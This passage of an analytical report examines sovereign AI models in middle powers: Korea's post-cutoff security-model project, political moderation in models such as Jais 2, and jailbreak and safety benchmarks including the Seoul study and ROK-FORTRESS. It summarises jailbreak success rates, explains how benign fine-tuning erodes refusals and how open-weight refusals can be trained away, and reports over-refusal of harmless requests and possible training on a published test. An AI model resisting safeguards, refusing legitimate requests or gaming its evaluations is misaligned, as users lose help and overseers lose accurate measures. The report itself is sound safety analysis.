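If Naver used all of them for one training run, the run would pass the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations in about 33 days. A.X K2 used about a sixth of that amount. A project that started as fine-tuning could therefore produce one of the largest training runs in any middle power, mostly at a company's expense.

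The timetable has slipped. In July, Bae said that public bodies would start using the model before the end of the year, according to *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year* (Lee Gyu-lee, 2026). If support starts in late September, the interim review would come five months later, in about February 2027, and the full project would run to about July 2027.

It is also unclear how good the model has to be. Koreans call it "K-Mythos", and the consortium's final target is performance comparable to Mythos. But Jeon Eun-suk, who runs the security business at LG CNS, a consortium member, told Nam Hyuk-woo (2026), in *'Dependence on Foreign AI Has Limits'*, that developers were using the Chinese model GLM 5.3 as their practical comparison. Park Jin-hyung (2026), in the Korean-language *Security AI to Revive K-Security*, quotes Kim Seung-joo of Korea University, who wants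 the government to say whether its goal is to use a domestic foundation model or to build a cybersecurity AI that can compete with the world's best. These goals could lead to different choices, since the fastest way to build a good security model may be to start from a foreign one.

The consortium has security data that foreign developers lack. It has collected about 830 terabytes and plans to include real attack logs from bodies such as Korea's nuclear operator and its financial security institute. Jeon thinks records of North Korean attacks will be a particular strength. She also hopes to sell the result abroad, where customers already pay for Korean information about North Korean hackers, so the project is partly industrial.

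### Britain and the European Union

European politicians reacted within days. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can shut it off. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Britain and Singapore. Nolan (2026) collected these reactions in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* four days after the order, too early for any of them to have led to public funding.

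The European Commission published its technological sovereignty package nine days before the order, so the cutoff cannot have prompted it. The package also covers chips, cloud computing and open-source software, and one of its main goals is to triple Europe's data-centre capacity in five to seven years. Only about 10 percent of public cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European sovereignty standard. The cutoff may help the Commission get the package passed or strengthened, but that effect would be hard to measure.

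Britain's contract with Doubleword to host open-weight models is a sensible precaution against a cutoff, but industrial policy explains it at least as well, because it came six months after the order and through a programme meant to help British startups. The Lumen Sovereign project is even harder to attribute to the cutoff. Its 13 institutions had already joined when Cosine announced it in June, and they probably did not negotiate their memoranda in the two and a half weeks between the order and the end of that month.

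Canada had also been investing before the summer. *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park Chan-kyong, 2026) lists Canada with Japan, Britain and the EU as part of a broader push for AI sovereignty, not as a government responding to the June order.

### Did the cutoff cause more building?

CNAS's count of state-backed projects cannot show whether the cutoff led to more of them, because it ends in June 2026 and most of the growth came earlier. The last two half-years it covers had 51 and 41 new projects, and totals of this size can vary by six or seven by chance. A total in the fifties for the second half of 2026 would therefore be unremarkable. The cutoff would look like a likely cause only if CNAS found well over 60, and even then, some of those projects would have been in preparation for months.

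Korea offers better evidence, since Seoul tried to get access to foreign models before June and commissioned its own afterwards. Fear of Mythos itself, the main rival explanation, probably contributed, but officials had known about Mythos since April without announcing a domestic version. Two weeks after the order, *US-China 'AI Cyberweapon' Race* (Yoo, 2026) still described Korea as relying on private alliances and foreign models. The cutoff probably caused the cybersecurity project, or at least brought it forward.

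Explanations that cite the cutoff need some care, though. Jeon says LG CNS proposed a security model to its sister company LG AI Research in April, and she cites a temporary American restriction on foreign users as one reason. If she means the June order, it came two months after the proposal. The release of Mythos in April is a more likely reason for the proposal, and the cutoff may have become the stated reason later because it is so persuasive.

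The cutoff is less clearly the reason for Korea's frontier project. In July Bae said that a model like Mythos would need about 10,000 chips, costing 3.5 trillion won, and that he was still trying to persuade finance officials. In October he said the project was needed to respond to cyber threats and to solve problems that AI could not solve before. Lee Gyu-lee attributes the change of plan to the speed of AI progress that Mythos showed. The cutoff may have helped Bae secure the funding, but the government could have wanted the same project even if it had never lost access.

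### A safety order that foreigners saw as a kill switch

The US government said it acted because a dangerous model had a security flaw. Abroad, the flaw received much less attention than its power to switch the model off. Stanford FSI summarised a workshop held five days after the order and found that the main international concern was an American "kill switch", and that debates about AI sovereignty seldom focus on catastrophic risks. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, responded by criticising Britain for putting safety ahead of building competitive AI.

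The American order encouraged this interpretation because it left Americans free to use the model, which is odd if the flaw was serious. Foreign governments also had no agreed way to judge whether a recall was justified. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much new capability they give an attacker, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into an attack and how easy they are to find. A shared scale might help allies tell a recall made for safety from one used as trade pressure, but Anthropic is drafting this one with American technology companies.

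Korea took the danger more seriously than most, but its response could still add to it. LG AI Research will strengthen the offensive skills of the model it contributes, because finding flaws for defenders requires the same reasoning an attacker would use. LG CNS plans to run attack simulations in a closed environment and require human approval for high-risk actions. But Lee Na-yeon reports that the ministry intends the finished model to be open source, and those controls would not apply to anyone who downloaded the weights. Publishing the model would probably change little if it is only as good as GLM 5.3, but if it matches Mythos, Korea would be giving away abilities that Washington did not want foreigners to access even with safeguards in place.

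## Evidence on political control of what models say

A country that relies on foreign models also relies on what those models tell its citizens. Officials who want a domestic model often talk about language, culture and history together. They may have any of three aims, only one of which is political control in the usual sense.

The most innocent aim is to serve a language that the large developers neglect. *Jais 2* (2026), which presents an Arabic model from the Emirates, gives this reason, saying that Arabic "continues to be underrepresented in global training corpora". The model's team comes from the Abu Dhabi company Inception, the American chipmaker Cerebras and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which also worked on K2 Think.

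Another aim is to correct what foreign models get wrong about the country. Estonia's foreign intelligence service complained in 2026 that DeepSeek hides key facts and inserts Chinese propaganda when people ask about Estonian security, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*. Yew and colleagues trace Taiwan's and South Korea's interest in having their own models to foreign models' answers on politically charged questions. Korea's complaint about the Dokdo islands shows how easily this aim turns into promoting the government's position. Japan does claim the islands, so a Korean model that denied any dispute would not be correcting a mistake.

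The third aim is to steer citizens towards the government's line. The clearest official statement of this aim comes from China, which is not a middle power. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) quotes its rule that generative AI must "uphold the Core Socialist Values". Middle powers usually give more practical reasons. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (Bondarenko, Lushnei and colleagues, 2025) collected public uses of national models and found projects for Bulgarian schools, Albanian legal translation, Swedish hospitals and Indian farmers. But a government that wanted to steer opinion would probably call it protecting the national culture, so the lack of an open statement is only weak evidence that it doesn't have this aim.

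### Where control can enter

Control can enter at five points, and the developers of Jais 2 have published enough to show how several of them work.

1. **Training data.** Jais 2 learned from more than 600 billion tokens of Arabic and 1.6 trillion of other text. A developer could leave opposition newspapers out of such a collection. Slant can also get in without anyone choosing it, because the web in some languages is already censored. Noels and colleagues cite a finding that Western models avoid topics banned in China when users write in the simplified characters of the mainland, but not in traditional ones.

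2. **Fine-tuning and preference training.** After fine-tuning a model on example answers, developers can reward it for producing the kind they prefer. The Jais team used a model to write about 116,000 safety examples, 66,000 of them on regional subjects such as repression, election integrity and megaprojects. Its written guidelines for territorial disputes ask for balance, but also for answers that fairly represent "the country's legal, historical, or strategic claims". On inequality, answers should mention government programmes where relevant, and also support marginalised groups' views if the data do. Where the model writing the examples could not follow the guidelines, it had to refuse.

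3. **System instructions.** An operator can put a hidden text in front of every conversation. The Jais team printed its safety text in Arabic and English, and the two differ. In Arabic, the team tells the model to stay completely neutral on politics and culture, and to give short, general answers that leave out details and do not mention any parties or viewpoints. The English text has no such instruction, so a foreign reader who checked only that version would miss it.

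4. **Filters.** A separate program can block a question before the model sees it, or an answer before the user does. The public service for the original Jais used hate-speech detectors and keyword filters. For Arabic models there is also FanarGuard, whose developers list the topics it covers in *FanarGuard* (2025). Their heading for political and geopolitical sensitivity contains only interfaith relations and the role of religious leaders, and most other topics concern family, gender or religion. This looks more like social conservatism than protection for rulers.

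5. **Procurement rules.** If a ministry requires schools to use one model, it doesn't change the model's answers, but it takes away the alternatives. The rule need not mention politics. A government can also make political tests a condition of approval, which would give developers a reason to train for them.

### Comparisons across countries

Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison, in *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*. They collected 1,118 questions and statements likely to trigger moderation, on politics, religion, sex, hate speech and generally dangerous subjects, and translated them into 13 languages. They gave samples of these to 15 models, reaching the online models through connections in 12 countries, including Saudi Arabia, Turkey, India and Brazil, and gathered more than 700,000 answers. Three AI judges voted on whether each answer was an outright refusal.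 Two of them, along with a classifier the team had trained, also checked for softer moderation such as evasion, heavy disclaimers or false information.

The models moderated 17 percent of the political prompts, compared with 53 percent of the hate speech and 70 percent of the generally dangerous prompts. The strongest political pattern was in how Chinese models handled prompts about China. When run on the researchers' own machines, Chinese models moderated 36 percent of these prompts, compared with 22 percent for other models. DeepSeek's online service moderated 47 percent, compared with 20 percent for competing online services.

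Much of the other variation has no obvious political cause. The models moderated 34 percent of Zulu prompts, more than in any other language, and Lipphardt and colleagues suspect that they were trained on too little Zulu to identify harmless prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated more than half of the political prompts about Germany when the connection came from India, compared with about 35 percent when it came from Germany and 29 percent when it came from Brazil.

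The study also defines moderation too broadly to measure censorship well, though its definition is reasonable for studying safety training. When Gemini disagreed with a statement that gay people are a burden on society, the study's classifier counted the answer as moderated. The classifier found soft moderation in 54 percent of answers, while the two general-purpose judges found it in about 16 percent. Human checkers agreed with the classifier 91 percent of the time, but they were applying the same broad definition.

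The study has a bigger gap in its coverage of middle powers. It includes only two models from these countries, Canada's Command A and France's Mistral Small, and neither is a state project. A test through a Turkish connection shows how American and Chinese services treat people in Turkey, but it included no Turkish models.

American models may already refuse to write some of the political criticism that restrictive governments want to suppress. Fortune (2026) reports a test by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. Its researchers, working from Australia, asked ten American and Chinese models to write political criticism. The models refused 34 percent of requests about five countries with restrictive speech laws, including Saudi Arabia, Turkey and Thailand, and 14 percent of requests about five freer countries. Refusal rates varied a lot between models. *Are LLMs Good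 Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) found, by contrast, that the country involved had no effect on refusals. It drew its prompts from existing controversial and censored material, so the results may differ because of the kind of request.

### Russia as a contrast case

Noels and colleagues asked 14 models to describe 2,371 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. The models refused only 3.3 percent of the time, but Russia's GigaChat and YandexGPT stood out. They refused most often in Russian and about people born in Russia, and they often gave the same stock reply for different people. When asked in Russian about Hunter Biden, YandexGPT answered that the internet had many sites on the subject. Repeating a stock reply suggests a separate filter, because a model that has learned to refuse tends to vary its wording.

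Even this pattern has other possible causes. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often to answer questions about people from the United States and other developed countries. Google was probably being cautious about its largest markets. Russian companies also have commercial reasons for caution, though theirs include fear of the state. The researchers also tested two models from middle powers, France's Mistral and Israel's Jamba, and report no home-country pattern for either.

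Models can also omit information, which is harder to notice than a refusal. Noels and colleagues counted an omission when a model left out praise or an accusation that at least 80 percent of the models included. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan seldom refused to discuss Chinese figures but left out a lot about them. The results on omissions are less reliable than those on refusals, because most of the models setting the standard were Western and they agreed on an alleged crime, or on efforts to combat one, for only nine of the 57 Chinese figures.

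### Tests of Gulf models

The best evidence on middle powers' own models comes from the Gulf, though the people who build those models produced much of it. *Arabic Dataset for LLM Safeguard Evaluation* (Ashraf, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the main test, written by researchers at the university behind Jais. The test has 5,799 questions, 3,073 of them about sensitive subjects in the Arab world. An AI judge marks each answer to the controversial questions twice, once from the government's point of view and once from the opposition's.

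In one example, the researchers asked Jais whether the Lebanese government was ignoring corruption. Its answer was no, which passed the government's test and failed the opposition's. When they asked for examples of corruption, Jais gave some, and the results were reversed. Its answers seem to have depended more on the wording of the question than on any political line.

Overall, the judge rated 58 percent of Jais's answers on regional subjects as harmful from the government's perspective and 40 percent as harmful from the opposition's. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the figures were 55 and 33 percent. The Emirati model was therefore slightly more likely than the American one to give answers that Arab governments would dislike. However, GPT-4o was also the judge, and when people checked Arabic answers, they found that almost half of those it had flagged as harmful were fine.

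The Jais 2 team reused the questions with GPT-5 as judge and changed one of the criteria. An answer now meets it by refusing, or by being unbiased and "politically correct" without attacking anyone. For regional disputes, the judge also asks whether the answer confirms "the country's narrative" and its historical claims. "The country" here means whichever Arab state the question concerns, so the test does not measure loyalty to the Emirates in particular. *Jais 2* gives results for about 30 models, including these:

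| Model | Home | Safe from the government's view | Safe from the opposition's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar-1-9B | Qatar | 97% | 99% |
| ALLaM-7B | Saudi Arabia | 94% | 96% |
| Jais 2 70B | Emirates | 89% | 93% |
| Falcon-H1-34B | Emirates | 84% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | China | 97% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B | China | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | United States | 92% | 96% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | United States | 78% | 95% |

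The Gulf models do not form a separate group. Two models from the same American or Chinese developer can differ more from each other than an Emirati model does from an American one. Models whose answers please the government also tend to please the opposition, which would be odd if their developers had trained them to take the government's side. A more likely explanation is that these models often refuse to answer or say very little.

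The Arabic system instruction has a much larger effect. When the team added its safety text to Jais 2 70B, the share of answers that were unsafe from the government's view fell from 11.3 to 0.9 percent, and from the opposition's view from 6.7 to 0.2 percent. The text is one page long and required no retraining. It removes arguments for the government as well as against it, so it is not propaganda. But it would suit a government that mainly wants citizens to stop discussing politics with a chatbot.

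There seem to be no comparable published tests of Turkey's T3 AI, India's Sarvam or Vietnam's pilot for public administration. There is little evidence that middle powers build models to steer their citizens. Evidence from the Gulf shows developers avoiding political trouble, and for most other countries there is hardly any evidence either way.

### Inherited refusals

A domestic model built on a foreign one can also inherit political positions that nobody in the country chose. Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI*, tested Chinese models that Japanese companies had retrained for their own market, and found that some still gave answers that followed the Chinese government's line. The companies presumably didn't intend to promote Beijing's views. The same could have happened to K2 Think, which is also built on a Chinese model.

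When a government builds on a downloaded model, the restrictions it inherits depend on where the original developer put them. Restrictions in the weights come with the download. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the refusals of DeepSeek's R1 model persist across languages and pass to distilled models, which are trained on its answers. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that people who use products built on DeepSeek may never know about the restrictions.

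*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found evidence to the contrary. It compared R1 with a set of mostly Western models on 100 questions about subjects sensitive in China. R1's answers differed clearly from the others', but those of a copy hosted by Amazon did not. On sensitive American subjects, the two versions of R1 gave almost indistinguishable answers. Lipphardt and colleagues' results for another DeepSeek model, V3, fall in between. The online service moderated 41 percent of prompts about religion in China, and the downloaded version about 24 percent. (According to their abstract, the downloaded version moderated more overall, but their detailed results show the reverse.) Some of DeepSeek's restrictions are probably in the weights and others in its service, so a ministry that runs the model itself would avoid only some of them.

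*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* found that Llama 3.1, an American model, also refuses political prompts that have almost no malicious intent. Llama is the most common base model in CNAS's index, so several governments' models may have inherited refusals that reflect Meta's caution, but nobody appears to have tested them for this.

Local training can also add restrictions. Qatar's Fanar-1-9B is based on Google's Gemma 2. In the Jais 2 team's test, Google's chat version of Gemma 2 gave answers that were safe from the government's point of view 87 percent of the time, ten percentage points less often than Fanar. According to China Media Project's *Guided Intelligence*, developers in India, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates have adapted Chinese models to censor human rights content or promote narrower definitions of rights.

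### Slant, intent and open weights

None of these tests can show what a government wanted. Noels and colleagues say that intent is often impossible to assess, and they use the word "censorship" without assuming intent. The same refusal could result from a minister's order, a company's legal caution or a shortage of Zulu text. Written instructions are better evidence of intent. The Jais 2 guidelines show that the developers, a university and two companies, made deliberate choices about political answers, but not that the Emirati government asked for them.

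Open weights make it much easier to trace the source of a model's slant. Outsiders can run the model without the operator's instructions and filters, compare it with its base model and look for the cause inside the network. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) isolated a pattern of internal activity in DeepSeek-R1 and in Qwen3 that is linked to Chinese government positions, then measured its effect on answers to 30 neutrally worded questions about subjects such as Tiananmen Square and Xinjiang. The same method could work on a Gulf or Indian model with open weights.

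Testing a model directly would not reveal what an official app adds. In a paper on moderation, Lipphardt et al. (2026) found that models' web interfaces were consistently more restrictive than the programming interfaces developers use. Most citizens will only see the web version, which outsiders have to test one question at a time.

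## Tests of cultural knowledge and of resistance to misuse

Governments usually promise a domestic model that understands the country, and that claim is easier to test than political slant. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested it, along with the models' resistance to misuse, in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*. The Seoul National University team compared ten models in English, French, Chinese, Korean, Thai and Norwegian. Its definition of a sovereign model does not require state funding, so it includes models from France's Mistral and China's Alibaba.

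### Knowledge of the home country

The researchers collected 787 multiple-choice questions, mostly from citizenship tests, school exams and civil service exams, and asked each model every question five times. On the Korean questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o got 87.6 percent right and Naver's HyperClovaX got 71.7 percent. On the Thai questions, GPT-4o got 72.7 percent and Typhoon, a Thai model from the company SCBX, got 45.8 percent. Only Alibaba's two Qwen2 models beat GPT-4o in their home language. Each got 85.3 percent on the Chinese questions, compared with 81.7 percent for GPT-4o.

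HyperClovaX beat the large Mistral and Alibaba models by about 15 points on Korean questions, so domestic training does seem to help, though not enough to match GPT-4o, the best American model. Among the small models, LG's Exaone came first in Korean, but it led Alibaba's by only about three questions out of 145.

The results are worse for developers who adapted a foreign model. Typhoon and a Nordic model from the research centre AI Sweden are both built on Meta's Llama3-8B. In Thai and Norwegian respectively, each scored about a point below Llama itself, which means that local training brought no measurable gain in knowledge. (AI Sweden's model officially supports Norwegian, but a test in Swedish might have been kinder to it.)

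Chae and colleagues also recruited 15 native speakers, two or three per country, to score anonymised answers from 1 to 5. The models answered five questions about each country's customs and continued a passage from one of its famous novels. On the customs questions, Typhoon scored 3.0 for Thai fluency and Llama scored 1.0, so SCBX's training did teach the model to write better Thai. The Nordic model scored 1.3 in Norwegian, half of Llama's 2.6.

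The three Korean raters gave GPT-4o 4.8 for cultural fit on the customs questions and HyperClovaX 4.3. For the novel, they gave HyperClovaX 4.7 and GPT-4o 4.3. These differences of about half a point mean little, because there were so few raters and they agreed only moderately. Both Korean models told a foreigner that guests at a Korean wedding should wear traditional dress, which guests don't normally do.

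These models date from 2024, but newer ones have not reversed the result. LG AI Research's *K-EXAONE-2.0-750B-A37B*, the information page for the model LG entered in the second round of Korea's competition, includes results on CLIcK, a test of Korean language and culture that Chae's team also drew on. K-EXAONE 2.0 scored 84.2, while three Chinese open models, GLM-5.1, Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored between 88.7 and 91.6. LG has no incentive to overstate its rivals' scores, so the largest model ever built in Korea probably knows less about Korea than these Chinese models, which anyone in Korea can download.

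### Jailbreak rates in the Seoul study

For the misuse test, the researchers wrote ten harmful requests, two each on crime, exploitation, hate speech, self-harm and sensitive history. They put each request into each of 75 ready-made jailbreak texts, which gave 750 outputs per model. Llama3-8B gave harmful answers in 117 of the 750 outputs, or 15.6 percent. The rates for the other small models ranged from 32 to 74 percent.

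| Small model | Developer | Harmful answers out of 750 | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | Meta, United States | 117 | 15.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | Alibaba, China | 242 | 32.3% |
| Typhoon-Llama3-8B | SCBX, Thailand | 255 | 34.0% |
| Exaone3-7.8B | LG, South Korea | 274 | 36.5% |
| Nordic-Llama3-8B | AI Sweden | 531 | 70.8% |
| Ministral-8B | Mistral, France | 552 | 73.6% |

Chae and colleagues conclude that homegrown models are more vulnerable than those of the leading companies. That describes their table fairly, but the table includes only one leading company, Meta. The detailed results cover nine models, and the only American ones are two sizes of Llama. The larger Alibaba and Mistral models also failed more than half the time, compared with 14.5 percent for the larger Llama. The gap may only reflect that Meta was more careful than the other developers in the sample.

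The Thai and Nordic models allow the clearest comparison with Llama because they share its design, size and starting point, so any difference should come from what their developers did afterwards. Typhoon, the Thai model, gave harmful answers 2.2 times as often as Llama. The Nordic model did so 4.5 times as often, which is more than the two- to threefold increase the researchers describe. It also complied with five of the ten requests in their undisguised form, while Llama refused all ten.

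The test was limited to small models and one collection of attacks, and attackers have since found others. The 750 outputs come from only ten requests, so a model that always complies with one of them adds ten percentage points to its rate. Two such requests could explain Typhoon's gap of 18 points, but not the Nordic model's gap of 55. Two of the ten requests were for essays defending colonialism and slavery, which a history teacher might assign.

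### How harmless training weakens refusals

This could happen without anyone at SCBX or AI Sweden wanting a less safe model. A developer fine-tunes a model by adjusting its weights to make the example answers more likely. If the examples are about Thai food or Norwegian law, nearly all show the model answering helpfully and none show it declining, so nothing in the training penalises the model for losing the ability to decline.

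A little notation makes this clearer. Let g be the direction in which the weights must move to make the local answers more likely, and r the direction that makes refusing a harmful request more likely. A small training step of size η along g changes the log-probability of a refusal by roughly

η (g · r).

The product is often negative because "answer the question directly" is close to the opposite of "decline to answer", so each step slightly weakens the refusals. If the two directions were unrelated, the product would be zero and the refusals would remain. Adding some refusals to the training data moves g back towards r.

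*Lost in Refusal* (2026) used a guard model, an AI classifier that flags unsafe text, to score answers before and after harmless multilingual fine-tuning. Training on English, Korean or Chinese data alone raised the rate of unsafe answers in Korean by 7 to 12 points, so the local content of the data can't be the main cause. In one test, the rise in Korean was 8.7 points larger than the rise in English, so a developer who checked only in English would miss most of the increase.

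The damage seems largely repairable. On a test where plain fine-tuning raised the Korean rate by 10.5 points, two repair methods that use examples of refusals lowered it by 7.2 and 8.5 points. The researchers question how reliable a guard model's count is, though they still found the Korean rise when they compared only answers of the same length.

The Thai and Nordic results have another possible explanation. Meta published Llama3-8B in two versions, one before its safety training and one after. The Seoul team tested the safety-trained version, but describes Typhoon and the Nordic model as continuing the pre-training of Llama3-8B, which could mean either. If the developers started from the version without safety training, they had none of Meta's refusals to erode and added too few of their own. The result for users is the same, but these developers would need to do safety training from the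 beginning rather than protect what they inherited.

### Tests of current models in 2026

The most relevant newer test is *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), from the American company Scale AI and Korea's AI safety institute. It tested 14 models on 1,235 tasks involving weapons, political violence, crime and leaks of military or infrastructure secrets. Four of the models were Korean: LG's K-EXAONE, Upstage's Solar Open, Naver's HyperCLOVA X and Kakao's Kanana 2.

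The scoring is more informative than a count of successful jailbreaks. Each task has up to seven yes-or-no questions about what the answer reveals, and each question is weighted from 1 to 3 for severity. For example, if a task has three questions weighted 3, 2 and 1, an answer that reveals only the item weighted 2 scores 2/6, or 33 out of 100. A refusal scores zero. A model's risk score is its average over all tasks, and the 14 models' scores ranged from 6 to 51.

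Anthropic's two Claude models had the lowest risk. Solar Open was in the next group, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and o4-mini. The other three Korean models were in the riskiest group, along with DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 3. Lee and colleagues warn against reading too much into the Korean ranks, because experts had refined the attacks against American models. If anything, that should have made the Korean models look safer, since the attacks weren't tuned to them.

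Solar Open's result shows that a Korean developer with far less money than OpenAI can score in the same range on safety, so building a model domestically does not have to mean weak safety.

Most models gave away less in Korean than in English, by about 10 points on average, which the researchers had not expected. This was probably in part because the jailbreaks worked less well in translation. When the researchers made the harmful requests without jailbreaks, the five foreign open models complied more often in Korean than in English, by 6 points on average. HyperCLOVA X and Kanana 2 complied less often in Korean, and K-EXAONE and Solar Open about equally often. This result is probably the best safety argument for a domestic model in any of these tests, given how many Korean workplaces run Chinese open models.

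A model can also be safe only because it refuses too many requests to be useful. Lee and colleagues therefore paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same subject, and found that some models refused up to twice as many of the harmless ones in Korean. They report a similar trade-off in *KSAFE-MM* (2026), a Korean test that combines text and images. On its questions about Korean culture, HyperCLOVA X resisted attacks best but also refused most often.

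*Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026) tested Pixtral Large, a model from Mistral, the French company that Leicht proposes as Europe's fallback. The test used 363 harmful scenarios in English and Mexican Spanish, with and without images, and 18 native speakers rated the answers. Pixtral Large gave harmful answers 41.2 percent of the time, compared with 33.4 percent for Alibaba's Qwen Omni, 14.7 percent for GPT-5 and 11.3 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The threshold was low, because even a "mildly harmful" answer counted.

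Mistral's models are improving, though less than the paper suggests. Ford and colleagues compare Pixtral Large's 41.2 percent failure rate with 62.4 percent for an earlier Mistral model, but the older figure is for English only, and in English Pixtral Large failed about 50 percent of the time. Pixtral Large did better than Qwen Omni in Spanish but not in English, so a European ministry would need to test a model in the languages its staff use.

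### LG's tests of its own models

LG's published safety scores look much better than these results. LG AI Research's *K-EXAONE Technical Report* (2026) gives K-EXAONE a score of 96.1 on KGC-Safety, a Korean test that LG wrote. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored 92.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 73.0 and Alibaba's Qwen3 66.2. On WildJailbreak, a public test, K-EXAONE scored 89.9, above the two Chinese models but well below gpt-oss-120b's 98.2.

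LG later ran both versions of K-EXAONE on *ROK-FORTRESS* too, reporting the results so that a higher score is safer:

| Test | Who wrote it | K-EXAONE | K-EXAONE 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGC-Safety | LG | 96.1 | 99.8 |
| WildJailbreak | Outside researchers | 89.9 | Not on the model's page |
| *ROK-FORTRESS* | Scale AI and Korea's AI safety institute | 60.9 | 89.5 |

In LG's own measurements, K-EXAONE scored 96.1 on the company's test and 60.9 on a test developed elsewhere. The two tests are not equally hard, so the gap doesn't mean that LG cheated. DeepSeek V4 Pro shows a similar drop, from 82.8 to 47.6. But anyone who saw only the first score would badly overestimate how well K-EXAONE resists attacks.

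The design of KGC-Safety explains some of this. LG listed 226 kinds of risk and wrote ten test cases for each. Only a fifth of the 2,260 cases are in the adversarial category, and two-fifths are plain questions. LG presumably trained K-EXAONE with the same list in mind, and its competitors had never seen it. The test also does not seem to penalise unnecessary refusals, so a model that declined everything could score very well.

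Some of what it measures isn't safety in the usual sense either. Sixty of the 226 categories cover "Korean sensitivity", including territorial disputes and propaganda that breaks the country's National Security Act. LG judges these answers by Korean law and by what it calls verified historical consensus, so a foreign model that treats a territorial dispute as open could lose points. Korean sensitivity was gpt-oss-120b's weakest area, and leaving it out would cut K-EXAONE's lead from 3.6 points to about 2. Its inclusion is also a small sign of the narrative motive, although LG made the choice and the Korean government doesn't appear to have asked for it.

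A developer's own test is still useful for comparing its models with each other. LG's previous model, EXAONE 4.0, scored 58.0 on KGC-Safety, so the company evidently worked on safety before releasing K-EXAONE. Such a test can also cover local problems that foreign researchers might overlook, such as discrimination against North Korean defectors. But it is poor evidence that a model is safer than its rivals or would resist an attack its developer had not thought of.

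The improvement on *ROK-FORTRESS* is more impressive because LG did not write that test. K-EXAONE 2.0 beat all three Chinese models on it, including Qwen3.5, which scored 86.1. But the benchmark came out in May 2026, before LG released K-EXAONE 2.0 on 31 July. Scale AI had published 791 of the tasks with their scoring questions, so LG could have trained the model on similar prompts, deliberately or not. If Scale AI or the institute ran K-EXAONE 2.0 on the 444 unpublished tasks, the result would help show whether LG did.

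In its announcement, LG AI Research averaged the two results into a safety score of 94.6 and compared it with 89.0 for Qwen3.5. On the outside test alone, LG's model leads by 3.4 points instead of 5.6.

### What developers disclose about severe risks

The leading laboratories' safety policies mostly address whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack, and whether it might escape human control. Testing for these risks differs from counting jailbreaks because testers try to find out what the model could do for an attacker if it did not refuse, and whether it would pursue its own goals or hide its behaviour from its supervisors.

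Recent documents on the Korean national models contain little of this:

| Document | Safety tests with scores | Biological, cyber and loss-of-control testing |
|---|---|---|
| A.X K2 report, SK Telecom | 224 hostile Korean prompts | No measure of how much damage the model's help could do |
| K-EXAONE report, LG | WildJailbreak, KGC-Safety | No separate test of any of the three |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 page, LG | KGC-Safety, *ROK-FORTRESS* | Biological and cyber tasks inside one overall score; nothing on loss of control |

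*ROK-FORTRESS* comes closest to what the leading laboratories do. It includes 85 tasks about biological threats and 107 about chemical ones. LG could easily report K-EXAONE 2.0's score on each group, but its page gives only the total. Even separate scores would have limits, because AI judges assess the answers and nobody checks whether the instructions would work.

Other Korean developers mean different things by safety. KT's *Responsible AI Technical Report* (2025) describes a method for assessing AI services against the telecom company's own list of risks, which it adapted to Korean conditions and Korea's AI law. *KORMo* (2025), on an open Korean reasoning model, includes a section on the safety of the model's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. The researchers looked for swear words and sexual terms in the vocabulary and found them in several Korean companies' models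 as well. This check is reasonable, but it does not address catastrophic risk.

Safety practices were worse among the smaller developers in the Seoul study. Chae and colleagues found no documented safety measures for Typhoon or the Nordic model. Other developers had published safety results, but it was often unclear whether these applied to later versions.

LG has a decent excuse for not testing further. K-EXAONE 2.0 scores below all three Chinese open models on its page in graduate-level science and software engineering. Someone who wanted help with a weapon could download a stronger model, so K-EXAONE adds little to the danger. This excuse weakens as the models improve. LG's score on one test of fixing real software rose from 49.4 to 68.2 between versions, and Korea is now funding a cybersecurity model and a frontier model.

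The excuse also doesn't apply to local secrets. One part of *ROK-FORTRESS* consists of requests for sensitive details of military sites and infrastructure, because a model may have memorised documents that somebody accidentally exposed online. A model trained on a lot of Korean text might have memorised more of these than a stronger foreign model. Korean developers are well placed to check for this, and have good reason to, since North Korea can also download the weights.

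### Safeguards once the weights are public

Most state-backed models have open weights, so anyone can train away their refusals. A refusal rate describes only the model as its developer published it. The Thai and Nordic results also suggest that a developer can end up with weak refusals unintentionally. For an open model, its capabilities without safeguards matter more than its refusal rate, but developers of domestic models seldom report those capabilities.

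Companies that keep their weights private can also put a classifier in front of the model, watch for suspicious customers, close accounts, and withdraw or fix the model for everyone at once, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5. LG could do these things for its own hosted service, but not for copies of K-EXAONE 2.0 on other people's machines. For those, it can publish a safer version and ask people to install it.

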